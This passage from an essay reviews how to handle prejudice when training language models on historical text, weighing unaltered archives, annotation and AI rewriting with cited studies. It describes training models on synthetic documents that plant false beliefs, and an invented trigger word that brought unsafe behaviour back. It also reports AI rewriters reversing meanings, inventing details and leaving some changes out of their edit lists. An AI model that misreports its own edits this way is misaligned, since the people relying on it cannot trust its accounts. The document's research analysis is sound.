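Luo and colleagues also worry that modern social values could leak into the model, which would be harder to detect than a stray modern fact. Rewriting would add those values deliberately, making a vintage model less reliable as evidence of period attitudes. This argument doesn't apply to a customer service chatbot, which doesn't need to reflect those attitudes.

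 That argument does nothing for the developer of a customer service chatbot, who has no use for the attitudes of 1887.

### Offensive output and access

A model trained on unaltered text will sometimes repeat the prejudices in that text. Kocur prompted two of the Wieszcz models with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The middle-sized one produced an antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest invented sober-looking population statistics that contradicted each other, which might mislead a reader more easily than the stereotype.

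Kocur argues that suppressing such output would make the model less useful for historical research, because the output shows that the model has learned its sources without sanitising them. But Kocur also calls the output a hazard, and thinks the danger depends on who sees it and how. A researcher who downloads a documented model is in a different position from a member of the public who gets the same sentence from a chatbot without asking for it.

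Kocur tested how often the largest model produces prejudiced text unprompted by having it continue 2,577 neutral openings. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of those by hand and judged 3 to be prejudiced, which suggests a rate of around 1% of all continuations, with a very wide margin of error. Five modern language models then classified an earlier set of the same kind, and the share they labelled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. This disagreement should worry supporters of rewriting too, because a pipeline like the one at Pleias relies on a language model to identify which passages are bad enough to change.

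The four projects deal with the hazard in different ways.

| Model | Training text | Offensive output | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, from Levine and colleagues | English before 1931 | One-sentence warning at release; filter on the public chatbot added later | Model open to download; training data unreleased |
| Ranke-4B, from Göttlich and colleagues | Text up to five cutoffs, 1913–1946 | "Responsible access framework" planned | Public release of data, code and model checkpoints planned |
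| TypewriterLM, from Luo and colleagues | English, 1700–1913 | Warnings and guardrails promised for future releases | Model and datasets open |
| Wieszcz-XIX, from Kocur | Polish, 1800–1918 | Content warning and terms of use; advice against public chat without a filter and visible framing | Models, text and code open |

The filter on talkie is a second model that hides flagged replies behind a button marked "Show it anyway". In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique on the Canadian history site Active History, Polay, Farr and Jack consider this far too little. They asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, and it answered that the races should be kept apart. A casual user takes a label such as "potentially inappropriate" to mean that the answer is rude. They would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and, at best, one narrow view of the past.

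Kocur's policy seems the most sensible of the four because it leaves the evidence intact for researchers and applies the safeguards at the point of public use. However, anyone can download the models, and terms of use won't stop someone who wants to generate antisemitic text. This hardly matters at 349 million parameters, but it would matter more for a fluent model many times the size.

### What the archive leaves out

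Polay and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that even a faithful copy of the archive misrepresents the past. The published English of 1930 came mostly from white, male and elite writers. Much other writing never reached print, much of what did is not digitised, and most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed. A model trained on what remains, they write, "speaks confidently for the past in the voice of its narrowest slice".

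Historians have made this point about archives for decades. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history when people make sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to tell a story, and decide which stories matter. Phibba, who was enslaved, could not place an advertisement of her own, so her silence began when the sources were made.

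Building a corpus creates more gaps, some for trivial reasons. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard's library. Four fifths of the Wieszcz corpus comes from a single digitising institution, and it lacks the Polish National Library's newspapers because the library's server blocked access to their text in the summer of 2026. Kocur's cleaning program dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, which removed about half of the collection's digits and thinned out price lists and tables. Göttlich and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, citing another researcher's warning that models like theirs can never be neutral reconstructions and may reproduce colonial hierarchies.

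Leaving the record as written doesn't make the result fair or complete, though opponents of rewriting sometimes talk as if it did. The objection defeats that version of their view, but it doesn't show that developers should reword what survives. Replacing "shiftless" with a neutral word adds nothing that Doyle said, and it removes evidence of how newspapers treated people like him. Historians have learned a good deal about enslaved people from the ledgers of those who held them, and they needed those ledgers intact. Polay and colleagues themselves ask for the training data, a broader corpus, safety training after pretraining, and historians and archivists as partners in the design, but they don't ask anyone to rewrite the documents.

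Saidiya Hartman's essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) comes closer to defending invention. It concerns two girls who died aboard a slave ship and about whom the archive preserves little more than a few words from a trial. Hartman wanted to imagine a friendship between them but held back because nothing in the archive could support it. In the method Hartman calls critical fabulation, the writer tells what might have happened while making clear to the reader that it is conjecture. A training copy that mixes invented voices with real newspapers without marking them would lose that distinction between conjecture and record.

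### Filling the gaps with sources

The better reply to the objection is to add what is missing and say where it came from, as researchers did with the Dutch East India Company's wills. For newspapers, that would mean digitising the Irish, Black and women's press of the same decades and transcribing letters and testimony that were never printed. The team behind *BodleianLLM*, a one-year Bodleian Libraries project that began in September 2026, plans to train a model on Oxford's digitised collections and publish the data with it. Oxford's holdings have gaps too, but publishing the data would at least let other people see what is in the corpus and argue about what should be.

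Adding sources is consistent with every argument for fidelity because it changes no existing document. But it is slow and expensive, and small additions make up very little of a large corpus. A newly transcribed collection of 100 million tokens would be less than 0.2% of TypewriterLM's training text. A developer could repeat the collection ten times to bring it near 2%, but this would make its voices more prominent than they were in print at the time. That choice is defensible and the developer should disclose it, but it does more than leave the record as it was.

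Some gaps in the record will stay empty because nobody wrote anything down or the papers burned. A historian can notice that a mill's wage books are missing and wonder why. Pretraining only adjusts a model to predict the tokens that are there, so the missing books leave no trace in it unless someone adds a note about them to the corpus.

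## The case for adding context instead of changing the words

Archivists can write notes about gaps in the record that they can't fill, and they also write them about prejudiced documents. Supporters of annotation want to include such notes in the training copy, so that a model learns from the sneer at Doyle along with a note that a Boston newspaper printed it in 1887 and that it is false.

### What archives and museums do

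Institutions that put old collections online often publish a general statement on harmful language. Zijlma and Luthra open their paper with one because the Dutch East India Company records they reproduce contain offensive and distorted descriptions. Such a statement is quick to write and can cover millions of items, but it doesn't identify which items are offensive or explain what is wrong with them.

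Revising the catalogue takes much longer. Cataloguers wrote many descriptions decades ago, and these often share the outlook of the documents they summarise. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Bach and colleagues, 2025) reports that heritage professionals now review these descriptions, mostly by hand. This work is usually called critical cataloguing or reparative description. In a hypothetical case, a museum might retitle a photograph from "Native woman with basket" to "Basket weaver, name unknown". It would keep the former title in a note, because earlier scholars cited it and it shows how the museum used to describe people.

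Glossaries help with individual words. *Words Matter*, a 2018 publication for museums, explains the history of colonial and other sensitive terms in Dutch and English and suggests alternatives. DE-BIAS, a project for the European cultural heritage portal Europeana, extended this vocabulary to many more languages and built a tool that searches for the terms on a large scale.

A word list can't settle whether a term is offensive in a particular sentence. Zhao, Siro and Hollink explain in *LLMs as Annotators* that the Dutch word *inheems* ("indigenous") is derogatory when it describes a person and neutral when it describes a plant. They gave two language models 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941, each with one highlighted word, and asked whether the word was contentious by today's standards. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement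 and 0 for agreement at chance level. With the best instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.53 against the human annotators. Agreement was 0.51 among crowdworkers and 0.58 among experts.

The models' mistakes were mostly false alarms. Out of every 100 excerpts, GPT-4o with those instructions correctly flagged 19, wrongly flagged 11 and missed 6. More than a third of its warnings would therefore appear beside words that people had judged acceptable. Both models were especially likely to flag words about identity and colonial rule.

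All this work changes the description and leaves the document unchanged. A museum visitor can read both, but a description affects a model only if it is in the training copy. Even then, a note at the top of a book would appear only in the first passage unless developers repeated it.

### How a label changes what a model learns

Developers can add context as a date or source ("Boston newspaper, 1887"), a score for quality or harm, or written commentary such as Pleias's content warnings. Other researchers have tried harmfulness tags and written safety reflections.

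When a label comes before a passage, the model learns the probability of the text given the label, p(text | label), instead of p(text). Suppose the words "The Irish are" occur 1,000 times in a corpus.

| Source of the passage | Occurrences | Followed by an insult | Probability of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers of the 1880s | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Modern books and web pages | 800 | 8 | 1% |
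| Whole corpus | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% |

Without labels, the model's probability of an insult moves towards 6.8% wherever the surrounding words give no clue to the period. With labels, it moves towards 30% after the old label and 1% after the modern one. A historian can use the old label to see what an 1880s newspaper was likely to print, and a chatbot company can use the modern label. Labelling also reduces the prediction error, −log p, on each old insult from 2.7 to 1.2, so training does less to make insults more probable everywhere else.

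The prejudice is still in the model, however. If nobody supplies a label when using it, the probability of an insult is

p(insult) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068,

which is the same 6.8% as before. The developer has to put the modern label in front of every conversation, or hope that the user's own wording does the same job.

The position of a note also matters. A language model predicts text from left to right, so a comment after a passage doesn't affect how the model predicts the passage. The model learns the insult as usual, and then learns to follow it with criticism, or p(comment | passage). That habit could be useful in a chatbot, but it differs from what the model learns when a label comes before the passage.

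### Do models use the labels?

According to Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Keskar and colleagues (2019) were the first to put source codes in front of training documents so that users could choose a style. Dhingra and colleagues (2022) did the same with dates. Korbak and colleagues (2023) labelled pretraining text with scores from a model of human preferences so that users could ask for high-scoring text. Proposals to label harmful passages and keep them in the corpus descend directly from Korbak and colleagues' work.

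Gao and colleagues labelled each web page with the name of its website. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training text, averaged 56.7 on ten tests. The same model trained without labels averaged 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. When the team put Wikipedia's address in front of the text to be generated, the labelled model's output became several times less toxic than ordinary output. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without labels, though by less. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can leave unpleasant text in the corpus and still prevent most of it from appearing in the model's answers.

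A model trained only on labelled text averaged just 50.3 when given no label. Gao and colleagues fixed this by using unlabelled text for the last tenth of training. A developer using historical text would have to choose that last tenth carefully, because any 1887 newspapers in it would appear without labels.

Replacing the website names with random strings made no difference to the average score. The model apparently benefits from learning which documents belong together, regardless of what the label means. So it could learn to group the newspapers from 1887 without learning that their remarks about the Irish are false.

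Other results are more mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. On tests that began with five worked examples, a model trained with web addresses as labels matched the unlabelled model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Without the examples, the two finished almost level, at 46.9 and 46.7. Labelling pages with scores for educational quality brought no clear benefit, and adding those scores to the web addresses cancelled the gain. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to label old newspapers with a harm score, although harm and educational quality are different measures.

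Labels for topic and format did not speed up learning either, but they did help to steer what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues could strengthen the steering with a formula that works on the raw score a model gives each possible token before turning the scores into probabilities:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled output, and they mostly used 1.5. In the Irish example, the modern label with γ at 1.5 would lower the probability of an insult from 1% to about 0.4%, if all harmless continuations count as one outcome.

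Labelling training texts works less well when prompts are short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt. The models trained with labels did better on practical tasks when the prompt was long enough to reveal the type. People often ask chatbots short questions, which give a model little information about which of its sources to imitate.

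These experiments measured general knowledge, reasoning, toxicity and the quality of generated text. They did not test whether a model trained on newspapers labelled with their dates attributes a prejudice to the period it came from, which is the result supporters of annotation most want.

### Learning a claim despite the warning

A warning that a passage is false is harder to make effective than a date, because it is meant to keep the model from learning the passage's claims as true. Such warnings often fail, which is the best evidence against annotation.

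Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained language models on false claims. For each claim, they used a model to write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented it as true, and mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a golfer refusing to join a new league. Others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. Another model judged whether the trained model's answers matched the false claim or the truth.

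In one follow-up, the team put a disclaimer at the top of every training document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. The long version also identified the false parts. Both weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false.

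The way pretraining works makes this less surprising. Training raises the probability of every token in the claim, whether or not a disclaimer comes before it. A developer hopes to make the claim more likely only after a disclaimer, but these results suggest that it becomes more likely in general.

For old newspapers, how well a warning works depends largely on what else the model has learned. "All Irishmen are drunkards" conflicts with a great deal of modern text, so a warning might work as it did for the absurd claims. But if the same newspaper falsely blamed Irish labourers for a warehouse fire, nothing else in the corpus is likely to contradict the report, and a warning would probably do little. A vintage model has no modern text to contradict even the stereotype.

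The experiment also differs from pretraining in ways that probably make warnings look less effective. Slocum and colleagues retrained finished chatbots on documents written to be persuasive, and the chatbots typically came to believe a claim only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. One false report of a fire would have almost no effect, but the stereotype of the drunken Irishman could easily appear in thousands of newspaper items.

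One kind of warning that did work was an instruction, placed at the start of each training conversation, to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once the team removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suspect it had learned the claims as part of a role and not as facts. The instruction was less effective when placed above ordinary documents, which make up most historical text.

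Other researchers use a similar method to limit bad behaviour. They take the training examples that contain the behaviour and add an instruction asking for it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a single added instruction reduced unwanted side effects of training. A separate 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, reports lower toxicity among other benefits. A historical version might put "Write as a prejudiced Boston reporter of 1887 would" before the item about Doyle. Both papers tested fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, so the method might not work in pretraining.

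The instruction could also become a trigger for the old bias. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2025), researchers taught a model an invented word as a marker for unsafe behaviour. The behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the training prompts, and often even when the prompt negated the marker. Similarly, a student who asks a chatbot how Boston newspapers wrote in 1887 might get the reporter's opinions presented as the chatbot's own.

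Language models can learn to rely slightly more on some sources than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random codes. They trained a model on definitions that linked the codes to the people, and gave each definition one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the other never did. The model then trained on new definitions that had no matching questions and answers, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The difference was statistically significant, and larger in bigger models. The model still partly absorbed the definitions with the unreliable tag.

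*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related experiment in which models saw conflicting claims from two invented news outlets. The models learned to follow the more reliable outlet, even when the training examples matched it only 75% of the time. Models can also learn to express doubt in their own writing. *It's All Training* (2026) reports on models whose training text marked individual claims as confident or uncertain. When the larger models used mostly uncertain markers, their answers were less accurate and contained fewer claims, so the markers were a usable guide to quality.

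These signals probably worked where the disclaimers mostly failed because other training text confirmed one tag or outlet and contradicted the other. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed on the false claim, so a model could ignore the disclaimer without predicting the text any less accurately. Slocum and colleagues also found that attributing the documents to famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference. If this explanation is right, a warning on an 1887 newspaper will work better when the corpus also contains Irish newspapers and modern histories that show why the newspaper's claim is false.

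Correcting the text itself seems more dependable. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained separate models on the false posts, corrected versions and neutral text, then asked each model for 36 summaries, opinions and briefings. The claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 answers from the model trained on the false posts, 3 from the one trained on corrected posts and 1 from the one trained on neutral text.

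Tian and Rizoiu did not test the false posts with a warning attached, so their study does not directly compare correction with annotation. Even so, it favours rewriting for false factual claims, particularly because the model still repeated the arson story when the posts gave the right number, 24, but kept the misleading wording about arrests. Annotation always leaves such wording in place. But they could correct the posts from a police statement, and a rewriter working on an 1887 newspaper often has no comparable source.

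### Who writes the notes, and what they cost

Source labels take almost no extra work to add if a library has already catalogued the material, but generating labels with a model takes considerable computing time. Gao and colleagues used a model to give each web page a topic of two or three words, which took about 1,500 hours on graphics processors, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

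Written notes need far more text. The historical part of Common Corpus would make about 1.8 billion passages of 500 tokens each. Adding a 50-token note to each would add 89 billion tokens. Annotating only the worst 5% would add about 4 billion, but that is still 89 million notes, more than any group of historians could write. If the notes are written at all, language models will write most of them.

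Their notes will often sound too certain. Zhao and colleagues asked their two models to judge the same excerpts repeatedly, and each model nearly always repeated its answer, even on excerpts that divided the human annotators. Some bias is also hard to summarise in a note. Havens and colleagues discuss an archive's biography of Susan Binnie Anderson, a Scottish doctor who "found it difficult to keep her medical career going" as a young married woman with two small children. The biography contains no offensive words, but one reader might object that it treats motherhood as the obstacle and never mentions whether her husband's career suffered, while another might see a fair account of her life.

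People trained to look for bias also disagree about it. When five people marked omissions and stereotypes in descriptions from the same archive, their average agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Havens and colleagues conclude that bias depends on context and that heritage professionals must interpret what a model flags.

If the training program counts preachy notes when it measures prediction error, the model learns to write more of them, and millions of similar notes could produce a chatbot that lectures users who bring up the past. Developers can leave the notes out of that calculation, as Gao and colleagues did with their labels. The model then has the context without learning to imitate it, but it also isn't trained to explain what was wrong with the passage.

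Even a polite note can mislead. Calling the remark about Doyle "a prejudice of the time" suggests that everyone in 1887 shared it, which Irish Bostonians certainly did not. A better note would require research to identify who spread the stereotype and who disputed it. Zijlma and Luthra mention Flora, a 17-year-old who played a central part in the escape of nineteen enslaved people. Historians recognised her role after building and analysing a dataset, and because her name appears only briefly in the sources, a language model annotating one page at a time would have missed it.

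Developers could reasonably have software add dates and sources to every text and have historians write careful notes on the terms and stereotypes that recur most often, much as *Words Matter* does for museums. One note on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman could serve thousands of passages, and if Irish American historians corrected the note, the correction would apply to all of them.

The notes also have to stay with the text when it is copied. Scientific journals mark retracted papers, yet Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a corpus of research papers, and 79% of them did not mention the retraction. In a legal dataset, 95.5% of the errors that the European Union had officially corrected were still uncorrected. Notes in a separate file could easily be lost in the same way. Notes inside the text are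 safer, but they need clear marks at both ends so that a historian can remove them and recover the newspaper's exact words. Each note should also have a date and an author, because the notes will eventually be historical documents too.

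## What rewriting does to the facts in a text

Adding a note to a newspaper article may not change what a model learns from it, but the note leaves the original words in place. Rewriting replaces them, so it is useful only if it removes the prejudice and keeps the facts. Few passages have been published in both their original and rewritten forms, and in most of those, some facts changed along with the tone.

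### A contested election

Arnett and colleagues print two examples of rewritten newspaper text, one of them a column of political news from about 1889. John Mercer Langston, a Black Republican, had run for Congress in Virginia's Fourth District and was contesting the result. The columnist reported Langston's claim that supporters of William Mahone, the state's Republican leader, had stolen votes. The columnist also predicted that Langston would never take the seat.

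| Original | Rewritten | In the rewriter's list of edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Langston, identified as Black | Langston, with no race given | Only in general terms |
| The "coolness" of Langston's announcement | Its "boldness" | Yes |
| "stole votes" | "mishandled votes" | Yes |
| "disposing of" Black politicians, with a slur | "addressing the concerns of African American leaders" | Only the slur |
| "white republicans" | "the republican party" | Yes |

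The history of the election shows how much these edits matter. Through Mahone's influence, a white candidate named Arnold won the party's nomination, so Langston ran as an independent Republican. According to the Dictionary of Virginia Biography, the official count was 13,298 votes for Edward Venable, the Democrat, 12,657 for Langston and 3,207 for Arnold. Langston then gave Congress extensive evidence of dishonesty in the voting and the count, and Democrats accused Republicans of misconduct in return. On 23 September 1890 the House of Representatives awarded Langston the seat. According to the Virginia Department of Historic Resources (2020), only seven months of the term remained by then, and most Democratic members boycotted the swearing-in.

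The New York Public Library's *John Mercer Langston* describes "substantial fraud, bribery and vote-suppression" in the election, so "stole" was a reasonable word. "Mishandled", which replaced it, could describe a clerk's mistake. The rewriter listed this edit as a way "to reduce the tone of accusation", so a procedure meant to remove racism weakened the accusation of election theft that Langston, a Black candidate, had made.

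The columnist may have blamed the wrong people, since the Library of Virginia reports that officials disallowed many Democratic ballots because of corruption at the polls. The rewriter kept the doubtful part of the claim, the reference to Mahone's supporters, and made the better-supported part vaguer.

Changing "white republicans" to "the republican party" made the sentence false. The US House of Representatives profile *John Mercer Langston* describes strong opposition to Langston from white Republicans led by Mahone, in a region that was 65% Black. Even on the disputed official count, Langston received 12,657 of the 15,864 Republican votes, or about four in five. Keeping him out of Congress would have pleased the party's white leaders but angered most of its voters in the district.

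The most serious change was to the columnist's sneering joke that the administration was good at disposing of Black politicians in ways that white Republicans liked. As evidence, the columnist mentioned that the army's only Black officer had just received a post in Haiti, where Frederick Douglass was already the American minister. Langston had held Douglass's post from 1877 to 1885. The joke is ugly, but the columnist also seems to be making a serious criticism, that the party gave Black leaders jobs abroad to keep them out of the way at home.

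In the rewritten column, the administration is good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", and the Haitian appointment is an example. This praise directly follows the prediction that Langston will not get the seat, so the paragraph no longer makes sense. The rewriter's list of edits includes the removal of the slur but not the change from "disposing of" to "addressing the concerns of".

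### A report on race without race

The other Pleias example is about work in the South, apparently after the Civil War. The reporter writes that Black people do all the manual labour, while white people keep the shops, hold the offices and talk politics. He or she adds that many white people would rather be poor than do work they consider fit only for Black people. The reporter expects such places to decline, because Black workers can't support themselves and an equal number of "lazy whites".

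The rewriter changed "whites" to "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" to "laborers". The statement that all the field hands were Black became "all the field-hands are laborers", which is true by definition. The landowners now refuse manual work "no matter if poverty stares them in the face", which contradicts the description of them as wealthy. The reporter described a racial hierarchy that even poor white people defended, but the rewritten passage describes a class of idle rich people.

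One of the team's annotators noted that the original described this division of labour "in an objective way" and seemed critical of it. The annotator still gave it 2 out of 3 for racial prejudice, although objective descriptions score 0 on the team's scale. The passage contains a slur, which the reporter uses to describe other people's attitudes. Replacing that word would have been enough, but the rewriter also removed the reporter's criticism of white supremacy.

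This list of edits is also unreliable. The reporter wrote that some white people had no excuse except "pure cussedness", or stubbornness (the word is garbled in the scanned text). The rewriter changed this to "pure laziness" without listing the change, while claiming to have removed language that implied some people were inherently lazy.

Two examples can't establish an error rate. But Arnett and colleagues chose these two to illustrate their method, so the examples are unlikely to be among its worst results.

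### A lynching retold for a child

Some developers change the form of a text as well as its wording. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to turn potentially harmful web pages into 100 billion tokens of safer text, with twelve prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The aim was to "preserve essential factual information" while adding ethical context. Models trained with this and other measures complied with far fewer harmful requests, but that result doesn't show whether the rewriting preserved the facts.

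One example rewrites the caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original caption says that two of the three Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the United States. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old postcard of people "hanging from trees". The parent connects what happened to racism and to a lack of respect for "people who are different from us".

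The paper prints only the opening of this conversation, which omits the place (Duluth, Minnesota), the year (1920), the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. The phrase "different from us" implies that the parent and child are not Black. The opening also omits the souvenirs, which may be the most revealing detail in the caption because people who bought and posted such cards were evidently not ashamed of them.

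The rewriter invented the trees. On 15 June 1920 a mob of at least a thousand people broke into the Duluth jail and seized three Black circus workers, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. The mob hanged them from a light pole a block away. The caption doesn't mention what the men were hanging from, and the rewriter probably added trees because they are common in descriptions of lynching. The trees make the scene sound rural and perhaps secluded, when it happened on a street corner in an industrial city.

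The vagueness probably comes from the instructions. Maini and colleagues wanted every sentence to be safe when read in isolation, and "Two of the Black victims are still hanging" would probably fail that test. The conversation might suit a young child, but it is a poor substitute for the caption. The vagueness will do little harm to a model trained on the modern web, because many other pages describe the Duluth lynchings accurately. It could do more harm when the text being rewritten is a local newspaper from 1920, which may be the only source for much of what it reports.

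### A newsroom test

News text poses similar problems. In *BiasBlocker* (Nguyen, Baris-Schlicht and colleagues, 2023), journalists and developers from Australian, German and Arab media organisations took news-site sentences that media experts had annotated for bias and asked ChatGPT to remove subjective or discriminatory language from each one "without changing its semantic meaning".

ChatGPT often edited sentences that needed no change, replacing "fierce" with "passionate" and "decided" with "concluded". The prompt described every sentence as biased, so ChatGPT always found something to correct. The Pleias instructions avoid this problem by allowing the rewriter to return a passage unchanged.

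Other edits removed the point of the original sentence. A Fox News article warned that a wealth tax could end up "hurting middle-class families". ChatGPT wrote that the tax "may have potential consequences" for them, which could mean either harm or benefit. An article on the website AlterNet accused right-wing activists of using deceit and hysteria to stop the Equal Rights Amendment. In trying to be balanced, ChatGPT invented a second side, writing that "activists from various perspectives" were approaching legislators when the original sentence mentions only one side.

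In a report of a criminal charge, ChatGPT changed "an illegal alien" to "a person". The team seems to have liked this edit, but it removed the suspect's immigration status along with the loaded term. Editors disagree about whether that status belongs in a crime report, and ChatGPT removed it without being asked to. ChatGPT also missed some prejudice, leaving "Chinese coronavirus" in sentences where the writer clearly meant "Chinese" as an insult.

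### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Softened blame | "Stole votes" becomes "mishandled votes" | The rewriter treats an accusation as toxic |
| Lost identity | "Lazy whites" becomes "idle individuals" | The rewriter treats any mention of race as prejudice |
| Reversed meaning | "Disposing of" becomes "addressing the concerns of" | The rewriter replaces a hostile or ironic phrase with a polite one |
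| Invented detail | The Duluth victims hang from trees | The rewriter fills a gap with something common |
| Anachronism | A nineteenth-century reporter writes of "social dynamics" | The rewriter uses modern vocabulary |

Most of these examples come from older models. The best current models would probably not describe wealthy landowners as facing poverty. But developers who rewrite billions of tokens tend to use small, cheap models, and a better model won't necessarily fix errors that come from the instructions. If a developer asks for text without racial division or accusations, a more capable model may remove both more thoroughly.

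Strong models still have difficulty with irony, and a model that misses it when rewriting a text can easily turn a columnist's mockery into praise. For *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to identify emotions and irony in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. It averaged 94% accuracy on six basic emotions, but most of that could come from correctly reporting that an emotion was absent. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony. The researchers compared its answers with their own labels, which they admit could be wrong.

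Anachronisms introduced by rewriting matter to anyone studying the history of language. "African American" became the usual term only in the late 1980s. If it appeared often in training text dated 1889, a model would wrongly learn that newspapers of the time used it freely.

The errors also tend to be one-sided. In these examples, the rewriter mostly reduces blame, conflict and references to race. If it exaggerated blame as often as it softened it, many of the errors would cancel out over millions of passages. Since it doesn't, a larger corpus would repeat the distortion.

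### Choosing the wrong passages

Even careful rewriting depends on selecting the right passages, which the Pleias pipeline does with a small classifier called Celadon. Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on about 133,000 passages. The results for prejudice about race or origin were as follows.

| Label | Celadon: 0 | Celadon: 1 | Celadon: 2 | Celadon: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119,789 | 1,441 | 1,056 | 334 | 122,620 |
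| 1 | 982 | 2,225 | 283 | 79 | 3,569 |
| 2 | 948 | 247 | 3,162 | 187 | 4,544 |
| 3 | 544 | 127 | 253 | 1,641 | 2,565 |

Celadon found 1,641 (64%) of the 2,565 passages labelled 3, the worst score. It gave 544 of the 2,565 (21%) a score of 0. Of the 2,241 passages that it scored 3, 334 were false alarms with a label of 0. For the other four kinds of harm, it found between 57% (gender) and 69% (violence) of the passages labelled 3.

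These mistakes don't necessarily cause passages to be wrongly rewritten, because the treatment depends on the total of five scores. The invented editorial that urged readers to burn the Irish out of the ward had a total of 8. If Celadon missed the editorial's prejudice about origin, the total would fall to 5, and it would get a warning instead of a rewrite. A harmless passage that Celadon scored 3 for race would get a warning even if its other scores were all 0. Arnett and colleagues don't report how often such errors change the treatment.

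False alarms probably make up a larger share of Celadon's warnings in the full corpus than in the test. The team left many harmless passages out of the test set, and Celadon could wrongly flag any of them.

The labels come from another model, Llama 3.1, so the 64% measures how often Celadon's labels match Llama's. Some of Llama's labels are hard to defend. One writer demanded that the state free women held in convents against their will. Llama scored this 3 for gender prejudice, partly because the writer mentioned marriage and motherhood, and its explanation mistook the convent for a prison. Llama also gave an article about women voting in Utah a 3 for religious prejudice, partly because the article called non-Mormons "Gentiles", an ordinary word for them there. The test counts Celadon as correct when it reproduces such a label.

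Human scores aren't a fully reliable check either. One newspaper item describes a fight between four Native American men and several townspeople in a grocery store. Arnett and colleagues report its human score for prejudice about origin as 0 in one part of their paper and 2 in another. Llama gave it 3. Celadon's real miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

### Changes during transcription

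The facts in a text can change before anyone tries to remove prejudice from it. Older software for converting page images into text makes many mistakes, which slow training. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on its output achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Cleaning the output with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

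Newer transcription systems use language models that can read images, and they are more accurate. But Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents, so the team is building its own transcription system for period text. A modern fact in a fluent sentence is much harder to notice than an obvious error like the garbled name "Mrs. Clifford a eyo".

Spelling makes this kind of error easier to measure. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko (2025) tested 11 models on 1,030 pages from Russian books of 1750 to 1800. The best model got 3.36% of all characters wrong, but 9.83% of the characters specific to the period. Conventional software got at least 21% of all characters wrong. The models kept the old letter ї between 2% and 30% of the time, and usually replaced it with a newer form.

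Some models also made the opposite mistake, inserting medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform had abolished decades before these books appeared. Levchenko concludes that the models treat old Russian as a single style instead of distinguishing between its periods. A rewriter imitating the English of 1887 could make the same mistake by mixing in much older expressions.

Levchenko attributes the modern spellings to the models' training data. After a spelling reform in 1918, Russian publishers modernised older literature, and most digital editions followed them, so models trained on those editions treat the original spelling as an error. This explanation is plausible, but Levchenko could not inspect the training data to confirm it. It suggests that rewritten copies can become so common that a model changes the originals to match.

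Careful human work can prevent much of this. A small transcription model that Levchenko trained on 575 hand-corrected pages got 1.83% of characters wrong, fewer than any of the 11 general models.

### Measuring fidelity

Nobody can read billions of tokens of rewritten text, so developers need automatic checks. The simplest is to list every name, date and number in the original and look for each one in the new version. This would catch the loss of Duluth and 1920. But the rewritten column about Langston would pass, because it keeps every person, place and sum of money. The report on Southern labour would also pass, since it keeps South Carolina and the figure of 1,000 workers.

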